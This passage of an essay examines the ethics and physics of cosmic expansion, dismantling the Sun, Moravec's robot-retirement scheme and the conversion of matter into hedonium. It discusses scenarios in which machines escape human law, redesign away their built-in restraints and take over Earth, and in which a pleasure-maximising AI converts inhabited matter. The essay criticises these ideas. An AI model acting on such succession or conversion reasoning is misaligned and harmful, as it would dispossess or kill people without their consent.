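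These figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, has a constant density. If the acceleration turned out to be temporary or a measurement error, there might be no fixed limit on the galaxies we could reach, and a delay would not put any of them permanently beyond us.

### Whether speed requires Earth

Mercury is a better place to start than Earth, even though Earth has about 18 times its mass. Sunlight is almost seven times as strong at Mercury, and lifting a kilogram clear of the planet's gravity takes about a seventh as much energy. A square kilometre of solar panels there could therefore launch nearly 50 times as much material as one on Earth, even before allowing for Earth's clouds and air resistance. Armstrong and Sandberg's full swarm would use less than 0.1% of the total mass of the planets, so there is enough material without Earth's.

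Earth intercepts an even smaller share of the Sun's output, about one part in two billion on Ord's figures, so a swarm would lose almost nothing by letting that light through. But a swarm at Mercury's distance would lie between Earth and the Sun, so its builders would have to take care not to block that light. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) observes that a Dyson sphere closer to the Sun would reduce the energy reaching Earth's surface and make other life here much less likely to survive.

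Earth might stay fairly warm without direct sunlight. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) explains that a Dyson sphere must radiate all the energy it consumes as waste heat, unless it sends some out of the system. Much of the missing sunlight would therefore reach Earth as infrared. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would glow at roughly 630 K, far too cool to give off useful visible light. Earth would be dark, and plants cannot photosynthesise with infrared of that kind.

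Moving the swarm beyond Earth's orbit would leave the Sun visible, but the collectors would radiate heat back towards Earth. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) modelled a swarm of solar cells. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, the study found that a complete swarm outside Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 K. Peters concludes that life could persist inside a large sphere, but that people would need a way to control the planet's temperature.

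Peters therefore considers a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, which he told pv magazine would cover 22% of the sphere. It would turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3 K. That would supply enough energy for Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion launches in about two days. But the swarm would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, about 40% of Mercury's mass. Warming of 3 K would also be a lot to impose on people who have not agreed to it, since it is similar to the warming that pv magazine says the world is already heading for.

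A much smaller swarm near Mercury would be safer. If it caught 0.1% of the Sun's light and its collectors were evenly spread, it would dim the sunlight on Earth by about 0.1%, similar to the change over the Sun's 11-year cycle. It would need eight months for the fusion launches instead of six hours, but the delay need not put any galaxies out of reach. Cosmic expansion makes about three galaxies unreachable per year, while the launchers would send probes to about 35 per second, so they could target the most distant ones first. Blocking the rest of Earth's sunlight would add almost nothing to the settlement effort.

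### Dismantling the Sun

Some futurists expect advanced AI to go further and dismantle the Sun, perhaps within 10,000 years. The Sun contains more than 99% of the solar system's mass, which they regard as the main raw material for computers. Computers that avoid erasing information might need little energy to run, so matter could be scarcer than power. Supporters add that letting the Sun burn is irreversible, whereas a civilisation could later convert machines made from it into something else.

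Pulling the Sun apart would take as much energy as it now emits in roughly 20 million years. Fusing a small part of its hydrogen could supply this, because fusion releases thousands of times more energy per kilogram than it takes to lift a kilogram out of the Sun. But to finish in 10,000 years, the machines would have to work at about 2,000 times the Sun's present power. If just 1% of that escaped as heat, it would equal the output of 20 more Suns and burn Earth long before the Sun went dark.

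A civilisation would also have little reason to hurry. The Sun loses less than a billionth of its mass by shining for 10,000 years. A civilisation that wanted more matter sooner could begin with stars that have no inhabited planets. The few years of travel to the nearest ones would shrink the reachable universe by about a billionth.

Opponents argue that many people will always want to keep living on Earth, so dismantling the Sun soon would in practice mean killing them or moving them by force. Supporters reply that artificial lighting could imitate daylight using less than a billionth of the Sun's output. This might keep crops growing, but everyone on Earth would then depend on whoever ran the lights. Lighting that worked would reduce the harm, but the people living there would still need to consent.

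### What the hurry could justify taking

If spreading through the universe is worthwhile at all, the loss of three galaxies per year is a reason to start on Mercury sooner. It supports expansion by taking barren rock and a small part of the sunlight that would otherwise go to waste in space.

Competition could create much stronger time pressure. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that even a civilisation willing to leave the universe empty might claim it first, for fear of what others would do with it. Suppose two rival AI systems launch equally fast probes from Mercury a year apart. The first system's probes arrive first everywhere, so the second could lose nearly everything by launching a year late. But every rival has this reason to hurry, including those that would use the galaxies badly, so it is no evidence that the winner would create the most value. An enforceable agreement to wait would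 also remove the reason to hurry.

Using Earth's resources could save time mainly at the beginning, before Mercury has any industry. If someone commandeered the world's factories to build a first array of 700 square kilometres instead of one, the launches would come about five years earlier and reach about 15 more galaxies. That gain is about a billionth of the total. Someone who only adds up welfare might think it outweighs the hardship caused, but even on that view the seizure would be a mistake if it raised the chance of the whole project failing by more than one in a billion. A war over the factories could easily raise it by far more.

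## Moravec's proposal that humans retire on Earth while machines take space

Armstrong and Sandberg's machines would start on Mercury because it is a better place to build than Earth. Two decades earlier, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had proposed keeping the most powerful machines off Earth by law. Humans would stay on the planet and live on taxes from robot companies, while anyone who wanted to grow far beyond human limits would have to leave for space. But Moravec also thought that machines would use matter much better than humans do, and he expected competition among them to lead them to convert all of it. He held both ideas for years, though they are hard to reconcile.

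In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), Moravec observed that people need massive machinery to stay healthy in space, whereas small probes cross the solar system unprotected. Machines as intelligent as humans would therefore have an "overwhelming edge" in space industry, and people could keep up only by profoundly changing themselves. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he similarly argued that once machines could maintain, copy and improve themselves, human culture would no longer depend on human biology, and humanity would find itself "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

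### A pension from birth

*The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) explains how humans might live comfortably in the meantime. Moravec expected robots to reason like people by the 2030s and to take over farming, manufacturing and eventually almost all other work. People could still earn money by amusing one another, but they would spend it on goods from robot companies, and the robots would buy little from them. In the extreme case, robots would fill warehouses with essentials that nobody could afford. Shareholders would still collect dividends, but Moravec doubted that everyone else would tolerate a small class of hereditary capitalists.

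Moravec proposed extending the American social security system. The government would tax robot companies, add the money to the pension fund, and gradually lower the retirement age until it reached birth. He also mentions a proposal by James Albus, an automation expert at the US National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen shares in trusts that owned automated industries. Albus's plan would give people property of their own instead of a pension that depends on future tax laws.

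Only humans would vote on those laws, and protecting their pensions would be their main political task. They would do this partly by controlling what the companies wanted. In Moravec's design, powerful modules inside each company work out plans, and much simpler modules score the likely outcomes as good or bad. Legislators would decide what the scoring modules contained, perhaps including all of corporate law, with provisions on human rights and monopolies. Such a company would have no desire to cheat, although it might interpret the rules creatively until people had tuned them. If a company went wrong anyway, built-in orders would require the others to stop trading with it or to use force. Moravec suggests extending these police duties to defending Earth against threats from space.

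Moravec has "few qualms" about denying the vote even to very superior machines, because engineers can build a robot that enjoys serving. The same reasoning would permit breeding people to enjoy servitude, so it won't satisfy anyone who thinks digital minds could have interests.

### Leaving Earth and becoming an "Ex"

Some people would want to enhance themselves, perhaps by replacing their brains and bodies piece by piece with artificial parts. Moravec considers this dangerous because the laws built into companies would not bind a human. A person with the power of a large company but not its restraints might trample the planet. But a ban would drive the practice underground and lead to ugly confrontations.

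His compromise lets people on Earth improve their health, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wants to go further must renounce legal standing as a human being, which means giving up police protection, the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return they receive enough money to set up a comfortable home in space, and complete freedom there. Moravec repeats these terms almost word for word in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994). According to Dewdney's review, *We, robots?* (1999), Moravec's later book *Robot* kept the main features, including the taxes, the pensions from birth and the requirement to leave.

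Moravec calls the independent inhabitants of space "Exes". Some are ex-humans who took the payment. Others are ex-companies, which come about by accident. A robot company might open a research division on an asteroid, where it could run large or dangerous experiments without paying Earth's high taxes on them. If the parent company then went bankrupt, the division would carry on with nobody in charge.

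Ex-humans would never have had built-in laws. Ex-companies would start with them, but laws about customers and taxes seldom apply to a machine that never meets a human or gets taxed. Ex-companies would also keep redesigning themselves, with no voters to check that each new version kept the laws.

Moravec still expects much of the law to survive. Even a superintelligence could not foresee all the effects of dropping a long-tested principle, so it would have reason to be cautious. A reputation for honesty would also be valuable among immortal beings who could remember billions of others. But he says that "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter". An Ex that failed to keep up with its neighbours would probably be eaten, and its matter and energy would serve another's goals.

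### The calculation in "Pigs in Cyberspace"

Moravec (1992) argues in *Pigs in Cyberspace* that as robots spread, unclaimed territory becomes scarcer, so success depends more and more on making better use of the matter they already have. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec adds that the robots nearest Earth would be surrounded by others and unable to expand. They would have to compete by thinking, and any inert lump of matter they owned would be more useful as part of a computer. Eventually the whole inhabited region would become what he calls a cyberspace, in which every bit stores or processes something useful. He says that only an infinitesimal fraction of matter is doing interesting work today.

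Moravec then estimates how much a cyberspace could hold. He thinks that fewer than 10¹⁵ bits could encode the equivalent of a human brain. A body and its surroundings might take a thousand times as much, which makes 10¹⁸ bits per person. He puts the number of atoms in the solar system at about 10⁵⁶ and assumes that every 100 of them could store one bit. The rest is arithmetic:

10¹⁸ bits per person × 10⁶ people = 10²⁴ bits per city

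10⁵⁶ atoms ÷ 100 atoms per bit = 10⁵⁴ bits

10⁵⁴ bits ÷ 10²⁴ bits per city = 10³⁰ cities

One solar system could therefore hold far more cities of a million people than the visible universe has stars, a number Moravec puts at 10²². A galaxy of 10¹¹ stars could hold 10⁴¹ such cities. He gives 10⁵¹ for the visible universe, but his figure of 10¹¹ galaxies implies 10⁵².

These numbers measure storage, but a simulated person also needs computing power to have experiences. The 10³⁰ cities would contain 10³⁶ people. By an estimate Bostrom later used, a computer built around one star could run only about 10²⁵ human minds at once. If both figures were right, the inhabitants would have to take turns, and each would get about one second of life every 3,000 years. More energy-efficient computers could shorten the wait, but the limit would then depend on power as well as atoms.

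Moravec doesn't expect human cities to fill the cyberspace. Its inhabitants would have to earn their memory and computing time, and those that failed would shrink and disappear. A human mind would be at a great disadvantage because the system would have to translate everything into familiar objects for it, such as by showing account entries as gold coins. He compares such a mind to a person in a deep diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. People could become more competitive by giving up their simulated bodies and then replacing their mental processes with programs bought from AIs, but by the end they would no longer be human.

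The cities are only a unit of capacity, so the calculation doesn't show that the actual occupants would produce anything of value. Competition rewards whoever is good at getting and keeping resources. A mind that did nothing but outcompete its rivals might win all the matter in the solar system and enjoy none of it. Moravec's efficiency claim therefore supports the argument that machines would put resources to better use only if the winners would have good lives or achieve something else worth having.

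### What he expected to happen to Earth

The 10⁵⁶ atoms include Earth's, and an economy that rewards the best use of matter gives nobody a reason to exempt them. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* interview, Platt told Moravec that his system of robot companies seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, adding that everything would depend on how people made the machines and the laws that controlled them.

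Moravec then described a mass of competing machines that would use up the material around them and form a region of cyberspace "expanding outward toward Earth". In Platt's paraphrase, these machines would eventually be tempted to use the planet for their own purposes. Moravec said, "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions." He thought the takeover would be "swift and painless".

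Moravec took comfort from the idea that the machines would find human history interesting and recreate it in simulation. An excerpt from a book in progress, printed with Blair's interview, describes a bubble of cyberspace that travels as fast as any warning could and memorises the old universe "as it consumes it". Ex-humans in starships and entire alien biospheres would carry on inside the bubble without noticing the change. Moravec thinks they would be safer there than before, because they would belong to such powerful minds.

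If a simulation of a person is that person, these people would lose their homes and their independence but survive. Otherwise, they would all die and be replaced by copies with their memories. Either way, they would be dispossessed without a chance to refuse, because the bubble would arrive as soon as any warning of it. The machines would also decide what was worth keeping. Moravec told Platt, with some amusement, that they could use data compression to leave out whatever was redundant and unimportant.

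### Prediction or justification

Moravec often speaks as if he can only forecast events, with little influence over them. He told Platt that people like him were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". But a forecast that machines will take Earth doesn't justify their taking it. He also doesn't consistently treat the future as fixed. If everything depends on how people make the machines, they can try to make machines that leave Earth alone.

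In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, Moravec says that his book *Robot* mixes predictions with suggested actions. He warns that machines could "displace us from existence" rather quickly, and concludes that humans should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He repeats the advice in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000).

This is a case for voluntary replacement, but it is unclear when humans would no longer "contribute" and so be expected to bow out. If contributing means doing useful work, the proposal would have them bow out as soon as the retirement scheme began, since all they would do for the robot economy is vote and shop. If it includes making one another's lives better, they might never need to bow out.

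In the essays and interviews, Moravec offers no similar defence of a takeover by force. He doesn't argue that the Exes would have a right to Earth, or that the value they created would outweigh the loss to the people living there. When Platt asked about people who didn't want this kind of progress, Moravec replied that they would get used to it, and that consumers could choose whether to buy each new generation of robot. But someone who buys a robot cleaner hasn't agreed to give up the planet, and a takeover would also take it from people who never bought one.

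Moravec's enthusiasm seems to come from a love of novelty. He asked Platt whether anyone really wanted thousands more years of "the same old human soap opera", and promised far more interesting stories. This is a reason to build new kinds of mind and let them spread, but it doesn't require humanity to end, because a galaxy full of strange civilisations has more variety if it also includes a planet of humans.

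### Machines as humanity's children

Moravec welcomes replacement mainly because he thinks of intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children". He told Platt that robots would not make humans extinct any more than a new generation of children makes its parents extinct. The comparison also suggests that humans, like good parents, should help their successors and not stand in their way. Since some children look after elderly parents, Moravec hopes that people can persuade "tame" superintelligences to support them, at least "for a while".

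But parents make way for their children because they grow old and die. Humanity has no natural lifespan, and it already has biological children who expect to inherit the Earth. If machines replaced everyone, those children would lose their inheritance. Children also get the family house when their parents die or choose to give it away, not because they could make better use of it, and many legal systems bar a killer from inheriting from the victim. Even if machines count as family, the comparison supports humans choosing to give or leave them resources, and counts against machines forcing humans out.

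The proposal also depends on the machines continuing to resemble us. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) quotes Moravec's claim in *Robot* that intelligent machines will learn our skills and "share our goals and values". That might be true of the first ones, but the Exes would keep redesigning themselves under competitive pressure. They could replace their own emotions with a more profitable set, which human children can't do even if they reject their parents' values. Moravec expects the affairs of later minds to be as remote from human concerns as ours are from those of bacteria.

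Moravec's retirement scheme does not treat the machines as children. In describing it, he writes of "a worthy successor", a phrase that later advocates of AI succession also use, but he wants to keep the machines on Earth in "disenfranchised bondage". That would be a terrible way to bring up our children, and if the machines are tools instead, we owe them no inheritance. One could reply that the tame machines are servants and only the wild ones are heirs, but under this scheme an ex-company would become humanity's heir only because its parent company had gone bankrupt.

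### What would keep the machines away

Dewdney reads Moravec's rules as ways of getting superintelligences off the Earth and into space, where they can compete with and absorb one another freely. This might make the planet safer at first, but it would also put the solar system's most powerful beings beyond the reach of human law.

Human control might fail on Earth as well. Moravec expects companies competing for customers to build detailed models of human psychology and to steer people with subtle nudges, "like adults redirecting toddlers". But those same people would vote on the laws built into the companies. A law could forbid companies to influence elections, but voters under their influence might not notice if the law stopped working.

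Earth would depend on companies that still obeyed human law to defend it against the Exes, but Moravec expects the space frontier to develop faster than Earth's tame economy. If the two started equal, and industry doubled every ten years on Earth and every five years in space, the Exes would have about a thousand times as much industry as Earth after a century. Earth also receives only a tiny fraction of the Sun's light. Law-abiding companies could station their defences in space, where energy is plentiful, but the machines there would face the same competitive pressure to drop their restraints.

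In the long run, then, Earth would be safe only if the Exes chose to spare it. As a group they would give up little by doing so, because Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, about a millionth of Moravec's total for the solar system. But a single Ex with territory nearby might gain a great deal by taking the planet, so the others would have to be willing to punish it. Concern for reputation might help if an Ex that broke its promises to humans lost the trust of its peers. It would not help if the Exes thought humans too unimportant to matter, just as few people judge a business partner by how he treats bacteria.

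Humans would have much more influence before the first departures than after, when it would be too late to set conditions. They could require every machine and every ex-human to carry a permanent prohibition on harming Earth, and refuse to let anyone leave who might be able to remove it. The prohibition would be hard to verify in beings that redesign themselves, and would make leaving less attractive. Moravec rules it out for ex-humans by promising them "absolute freedom".

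To reserve Earth for humans, the prohibition would also have to protect the planet's sunlight and limit the heat reaching it, in addition to banning landing and mining. The partial Dyson swarm that Peters proposed in 2025, for example, would warm Earth without touching it.

### People who want to leave later

Even if the Exes respected the border, the division could be unfair to people born after it began. The first people to leave could choose from thousands of unclaimed asteroids. Someone born two centuries later might find every useful object taken, and the severance payment would then buy very little.

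Moravec says being eaten may be routine for people who "dally too long on slow Earth" before leaving. He compares them to newly hatched turtles crossing a beach under hungry birds. Some might arrange in advance for an established Ex to absorb them on good terms, which he likens to Faust taking bids for his soul. But people born late haven't dallied, and they would have to give up police protection when they most needed it.

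Locke held that people could take unclaimed land only if they left enough, and as good, for others. The first few homesteads in space would easily meet this condition, but in the future Moravec describes, the Exes who arrive early would break it by growing until nothing is left for anyone else.

Laws could reserve part of space for people who leave Earth later, and let them keep their legal protection when they go. This would give later generations somewhere to go, which reserving Earth alone does not. The reserve could be a small fraction of space. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, digital minds get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%. Ord thinks 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even 0.01% would give humans two million.

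However, a reserve in space would be harder to protect than a planet full of people. Probes would have to set out for distant galaxies before cosmic expansion put those galaxies out of reach, then hold each one for owners who might not arrive for billions of years. Humans who stayed at home would rely on machines to do this, and could not learn that a machine had broken its promise until light from the galaxy reached Earth.

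## Converting matter into hedonium or computronium

In Moravec's cyberspace every atom would help to store or process something, but the minds living there might not enjoy their lives. In futurist writing, computronium is matter arranged to perform as much computation as physics allows, and hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Physicists and engineers could determine whether a kilogram of matter is computronium. Recognising hedonium also requires knowing which physical processes feel good, and calling it the best use of the kilogram requires believing that pleasure is what matters.

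### Where the words come from

Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli of MIT introduced the word "computronium" in 1991 for programmable matter that could simulate almost any object. By 1998, people on a mailing list were using it for any matter optimised for computing. When one of them asked whether he had coined the word, Leitl (1998) pointed to a paper in which Margolus predicted that the most powerful computers would be large crystals of identical computing elements.

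An AI could want computronium without having any theory of value. The essay *On Eating the Sun* predicts that AI will dismantle the Sun because computation helps with almost any goal and competing AIs would fall behind without it. Neither reason implies that the result would be good.

The EA Forum's *Hedonium* traces the word "hedonium" to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman, who also defined "dolorium", matter optimised for pain. Some writers use "utilitronium" for matter optimised for whatever is ultimately good, such as satisfied preferences.

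Bostrom (2014), in *Science AMA series*, describes how an AI with hedonism as its final goal might save computing resources. It might simulate only the brain's reward circuitry and leave out memory, perception and language. It might also skip the fine detail of neurons, look up the results of common calculations in a table, or let many minds share most of the same machinery. Hedonium made this way would consist of simulated reward circuits with no projects, rather than a population of happy people. The digital minds that Shulman and Bostrom discuss, by contrast, could have projects and claims of their own.

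### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release heat. When a computer resets a bit to 0 whatever its previous value, two possible states become one, and the lost information has to go somewhere, such as into the random motion of nearby molecules. The minimum heat per bit is

*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, put this at 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

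If a brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second, as Bostrom assumed, and each operation erases one bit, the minimum power is 10¹⁷ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹, or about 0.0003 watts. A human body uses about 100 watts, enough to run roughly 340,000 such minds at that minimum.

Existing computers use about a billion times Landauer's minimum energy, according to Chattopadhyay and colleagues. At that rate, one simulated brain would need 290,000 watts, as much as 2,900 human bodies. The Blue Brain Project's supercomputer, which simulated brain tissue in detail, used about 400,000 watts according to *Information thermodynamics* (2024), while a human brain uses 10 to 20. Replacing people with simulated brains on hardware like this would produce less life from the same energy.

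Future computers might use even less energy than Landauer's minimum. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation in reversible steps, which can be run backwards and so erase nothing, though it needs extra memory to record its work. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) says that reversible devices are not yet ready for widespread use.

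They also think it is too simple to assume that erasing a bit always takes the same amount of energy. Suppose a particle in a cylinder represents 1 when it is in the top half and 0 when it is in the bottom half. Pushing a piston down until the particle must be in the bottom half erases the bit and takes work. If the piston moves slowly enough, letting it rise slowly afterwards recovers that work. Pushing it quickly produces additional, unrecoverable heat, and in modern computers such losses are far larger than Landauer's minimum. So 100 watts might one day support more than 340,000 minds, though those minds might have to think slowly.

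### How much a kilogram could compute

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculates the maximum speed and memory of a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Quantum mechanics limits a system with energy *E* to 2*E*/π*ħ* operations per second, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. A kilogram contains *mc*², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the limit is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, on a memory of about 10³¹ bits. The computer would have to convert all its mass into energy to reach this limit, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. He does not claim that anyone will reach the limit. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* puts the limit three to nine orders of magnitude lower, depending on how much of the computation runs in parallel.

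Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram has about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and performed 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total would be 10⁴⁰ operations per second. At 10¹⁷ operations per second per human mind, that is enough to run 10²³ minds, but each would have only 100 bits of memory. At Moravec's figure of 10¹⁵ bits per brain, the kilogram could hold 10 billion minds and run each of them 10 trillion times faster than a human brain.

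Heat would be a severe problem. At human speed and 0.0003 watts each, the 10 billion minds would release about 3 million watts, as much as a thousand electric kettles, inside a one-kilogram object. At full speed, with one erasure per operation, they would release more than a hundred times as much power as the sunlight that reaches Earth. Lloyd points out that reversible steps need not release heat, but correcting errors does. Computronium near these limits would have to be almost perfectly reversible and almost free of errors.

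### From watts to welfare

The figure of 340,000 is a comparison of minds only if computation is enough for experience, which the EA Forum's entry on astronomical waste explicitly assumes. If Crane is right to reject that idea, the 340,000 simulations would experience nothing, and replacing a human with them would only reduce the amount of enjoyment.

The figure also depends on how many bits a brain erases. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) estimates that one calculation with *N*-bit numbers loses between *N* and *N* log *N* bits. For 64-bit numbers that is 64 to 384 bits, which would cut the 340,000 minds to between 900 and 5,400. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) assumes more operations and 128 bits for each, and arrives at a minimum of 2.37 watts per brain.

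Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, warns that choosing a number of operations and then calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want". His examples range from 10¹¹ bits lost per second, assuming one bit each time a neuron fires, to 10²⁵ operations per second, a figure he once chose to be on the safe side. The table applies Landauer's minimum to each estimate, assuming one erased bit per operation where the source gives only operations.

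| Estimate | Bits erased per second | Minimum power per mind | Minds per 100 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, one bit per firing | 10¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ W | 340 billion |
| Bostrom | 10¹⁷ | 0.0003 W | 340,000 |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | 8 × 10²⁰ | 2.4 W | 42 |
| Sandberg, safe side | 10²⁵ | 29,000 W | 0.003 |

By the last estimate, the simulation would use almost 300 times as much energy as a human, even on a computer that has reached Landauer's minimum.

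Sandberg argues that AI need not imitate the brain. A computer can sort a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour, so machines can probably do intellectual work with far less energy than a brain simulation would need. But a more efficient program that does a person's job may not have a person's feelings, so the energy saving may not apply to producing welfare.

### Whether pleasure costs as much as pain

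The comparison also requires that welfare comes in amounts one can add together. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, imagines very efficient computers that run emulations of animal nervous systems. He defines *H* as the units of pleasure per joule from the best possible pleasure-producing hardware, and *D* as the equivalent for pain. "By symmetry," he writes, "my default expectation would be that H=D."

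People who designed minds from scratch could include much more intense pleasures than humans feel, even though the worst human pains feel stronger than the best pleasures. Shulman's explanation for this imbalance is that an animal loses far more offspring through a deadly injury than it gains from a single mating, so natural selection favored stronger pain.

Knutsson (2017) replies that nobody has explained what a unit of pleasure is. He compares Shulman's question to asking whether fear or pride uses energy more efficiently. One proposal is to count the smallest differences in pleasure that a subject can notice, but a machine that maximised this count might not feel especially good, which could seem like cheating. He adds that even if *H* equals *D*, the hardware for pain could be easier to build.

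In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics*, Magnus Vinding questions the assumption that happiness and suffering are symmetrical. He argues that suffering is a problem for whoever feels it, but nobody misses happiness that was never created. He also suspects that competition could favour future minds that suffer intensely, because suffering motivates them.

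The dispute affects how much risk someone converting matter should accept. If a project has a probability *q* of producing dolorium by mistake and otherwise produces hedonium, its expected value per joule is (1 − *q*)*H* − *qD*. If *H* equals *D*, this is positive when *q* is below 50%. For someone who weights a unit of pain 99 times as heavily as a unit of pleasure, *q* must be below 1%. Someone who thinks happiness can never make up for extreme suffering would accept no risk.

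### Whether pleasure is the only good

Most people also value friendship, knowledge and achievement, and a reward circuit without memory or language can have none of them. Hedonists usually reply that these things are good only because of how they feel. The LessWrong post *Hedonium is AI alignment* measures happiness by "valence", a number assigned to each moment of your life so that you would always rather relive a moment with a higher number. It argues for filling the universe with the highest valence possible, perhaps by using devices that simulate an enlightened monk at peak bliss.

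But ranking moments does not measure how much better one is than another. Scoring three moments 1, 2 and 3 puts them in the same order as scoring them 1, 10 and 1,000, but the totals are very different. Someone may also love to relive their happiest moment without wanting it to replace the rest of their life, let alone everyone else's.

Another reply is to build utilitronium that includes friendship and knowledge. This meets the objection, but each addition takes computing power and so reduces the advantage over humans. The result would also look less like a uniform material and more like a digital society, which is more appealing to create.

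### Whether copies add value

Repeating a single experience might be the way to make hedonium using the fewest resources. A computer could simulate the moment when someone accepts a marriage proposal and run it over and over, without simulating the relationship that led to it. Some people think that an exact repeat adds no value. If so, one copy would provide all the value available, and there would be no reason to convert a second asteroid or an inhabited planet.

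The view that exact copies don't count has the disturbing implication that torturing a simulated mind a second time in precisely the same way would do no further harm. Your headache would not matter either if someone in a distant galaxy had already had an identical one. One could say that repeated pain is always bad and only repeated pleasure loses its value, but this asymmetry needs a separate defence.

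Variety also takes little computing power if any difference is enough. A 127-bit code could give each of the 10³⁸ minds in Bostrom's supercluster a different memory. The objection therefore counts against hedonium only if it requires differences that matter to the experience, which would take more computing power.

Even the number of copies can be unclear. If a million euphoric minds shared 99% of their machinery, there might be a million pleasures or something closer to one. Sharing machinery is one of the shortcuts that would make hedonium efficient, but the more the minds share, the less certain the count.

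### Whether anyone could correct a mistake

If a civilisation converted everything and its theory of consciousness was wrong, minds with no memory, perception or language could not notice the error, and nobody else would be left to correct it. A defender might reply, as supporters of dismantling the Sun do, that the civilisation could later turn its machines into something else, but this would require keeping some minds able to change course, and it would not bring back the people the civilisation had killed.

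A hedonist can avoid much of the danger by converting a few asteroids first and studying the results, and waiting a century would lose only a tiny share of the reachable universe. This is a strong reason to delay while the doubts last, but it would not protect people from a civilisation that had become certain.

### Setting aside the Milky Way

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers telling an AI to do whatever is morally right, and supposes that the right action is whichever produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then turn the accessible universe into hedonium. Since human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, "a likely consequence is that we all die". Häggström (2014) quotes this passage in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*.

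Bostrom suggests letting the AI have everything except a small preserve, such as the Milky Way. A hundred billion galaxies would still be used to produce pleasure, while humans, other animals and their descendants could flourish in ours for billions of years. He says he would be inclined to prefer this.

Reserving the Milky Way would set aside one part in a hundred billion of the reachable galaxies on his count, or one part in 20 billion on Ord's more restrictive estimate. The latter is about the share that cosmic expansion puts out of reach every three months. The builders would still need to launch their probes from inside the Milky Way, but a small swarm near Mercury could do that. Reserving only the Earth and its share of sunlight would set aside far less.

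Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) describes a similar compromise. A wave of conversion would spread through everything outside the biosphere or the region where posthumans live, leaving a "negligible island" of minds that are merely very happy. This is a case for expansion that takes nothing from anyone. Most people who rejected conversion for themselves would presumably not care what happened to a rock on the far side of the Moon.

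Bostrom's preserve would spare the Milky Way while the other galaxies become hedonium. Häggström doubts that choosing it is compatible with giving morality great weight, if morality really is hedonistic utilitarianism. In his example, the preserve could mean 10²⁴ flourishing beings in the Milky Way instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. He suggests that excusing this loss because the Milky Way is a tiny fraction of the universe may be like excusing a murder because billions of other people are still alive. Yet he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, and admits that the argument from fractions might persuade him too.

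Häggström is right about a strict hedonistic utilitarian, who has to count the missing beings no matter how many others exist. But the fraction matters to someone who also cares about other things, because they can get nearly everything hedonism recommends and still keep a home for humanity.

### Who wants full conversion

Few works openly defend full conversion. *Hedonium is AI alignment* does, and its stated goal covers the entire universe, with no exception for inhabited planets. Bostrom uses the scenario to show that doing what is morally right might be bad for humans, and Häggström uses it to test how seriously Bostrom takes morality. Critical works such as *Eigenism* treat the replacement of humanity by contented digital minds as a reason to reject the utilitarian reasoning behind it. That is a fair use of the example, since utilitarians should accept what their theory implies or change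 the theory, but it is not evidence that many utilitarians want humanity to be replaced.

### Why a maximiser would not spare inhabited matter

A strict maximiser of pleasure values a person only for the pleasure that person feels or causes. On this view, the atoms in a human body are worth no more than any others, and they have better uses. A 70-kilogram person contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, enough to store 70 billion minds at Moravec's rate of 100 atoms per bit and 10¹⁵ bits per brain. The theory also sets no amount of pleasure that is enough, so converting 20 billion galaxies would not reduce the reason to convert the last inhabited planet.

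Such a maximiser would leave people alone only if taking their matter would reduce total pleasure, for example because they would fight back or because their knowledge was still useful. Neither reason would protect them from an AI that was powerful and knowledgeable enough.

Moral uncertainty can change this, depending on how one handles it. Suppose someone has a credence *c* in hedonism and otherwise believes that humanity's survival is what matters. One method gives each view equal influence by scoring its best available outcome as 1 and its worst as 0. If leaving the universe alone is also an option, the expected scores are:

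- full conversion: *c*
- conversion with the Milky Way set aside: *c*(1 − 10⁻¹¹) + (1 − *c*)
- no conversion: 1 − *c*

Full conversion beats the reserve only if *c* is above about 99.999999999%. For almost any lower credence, the reserve has the highest score.

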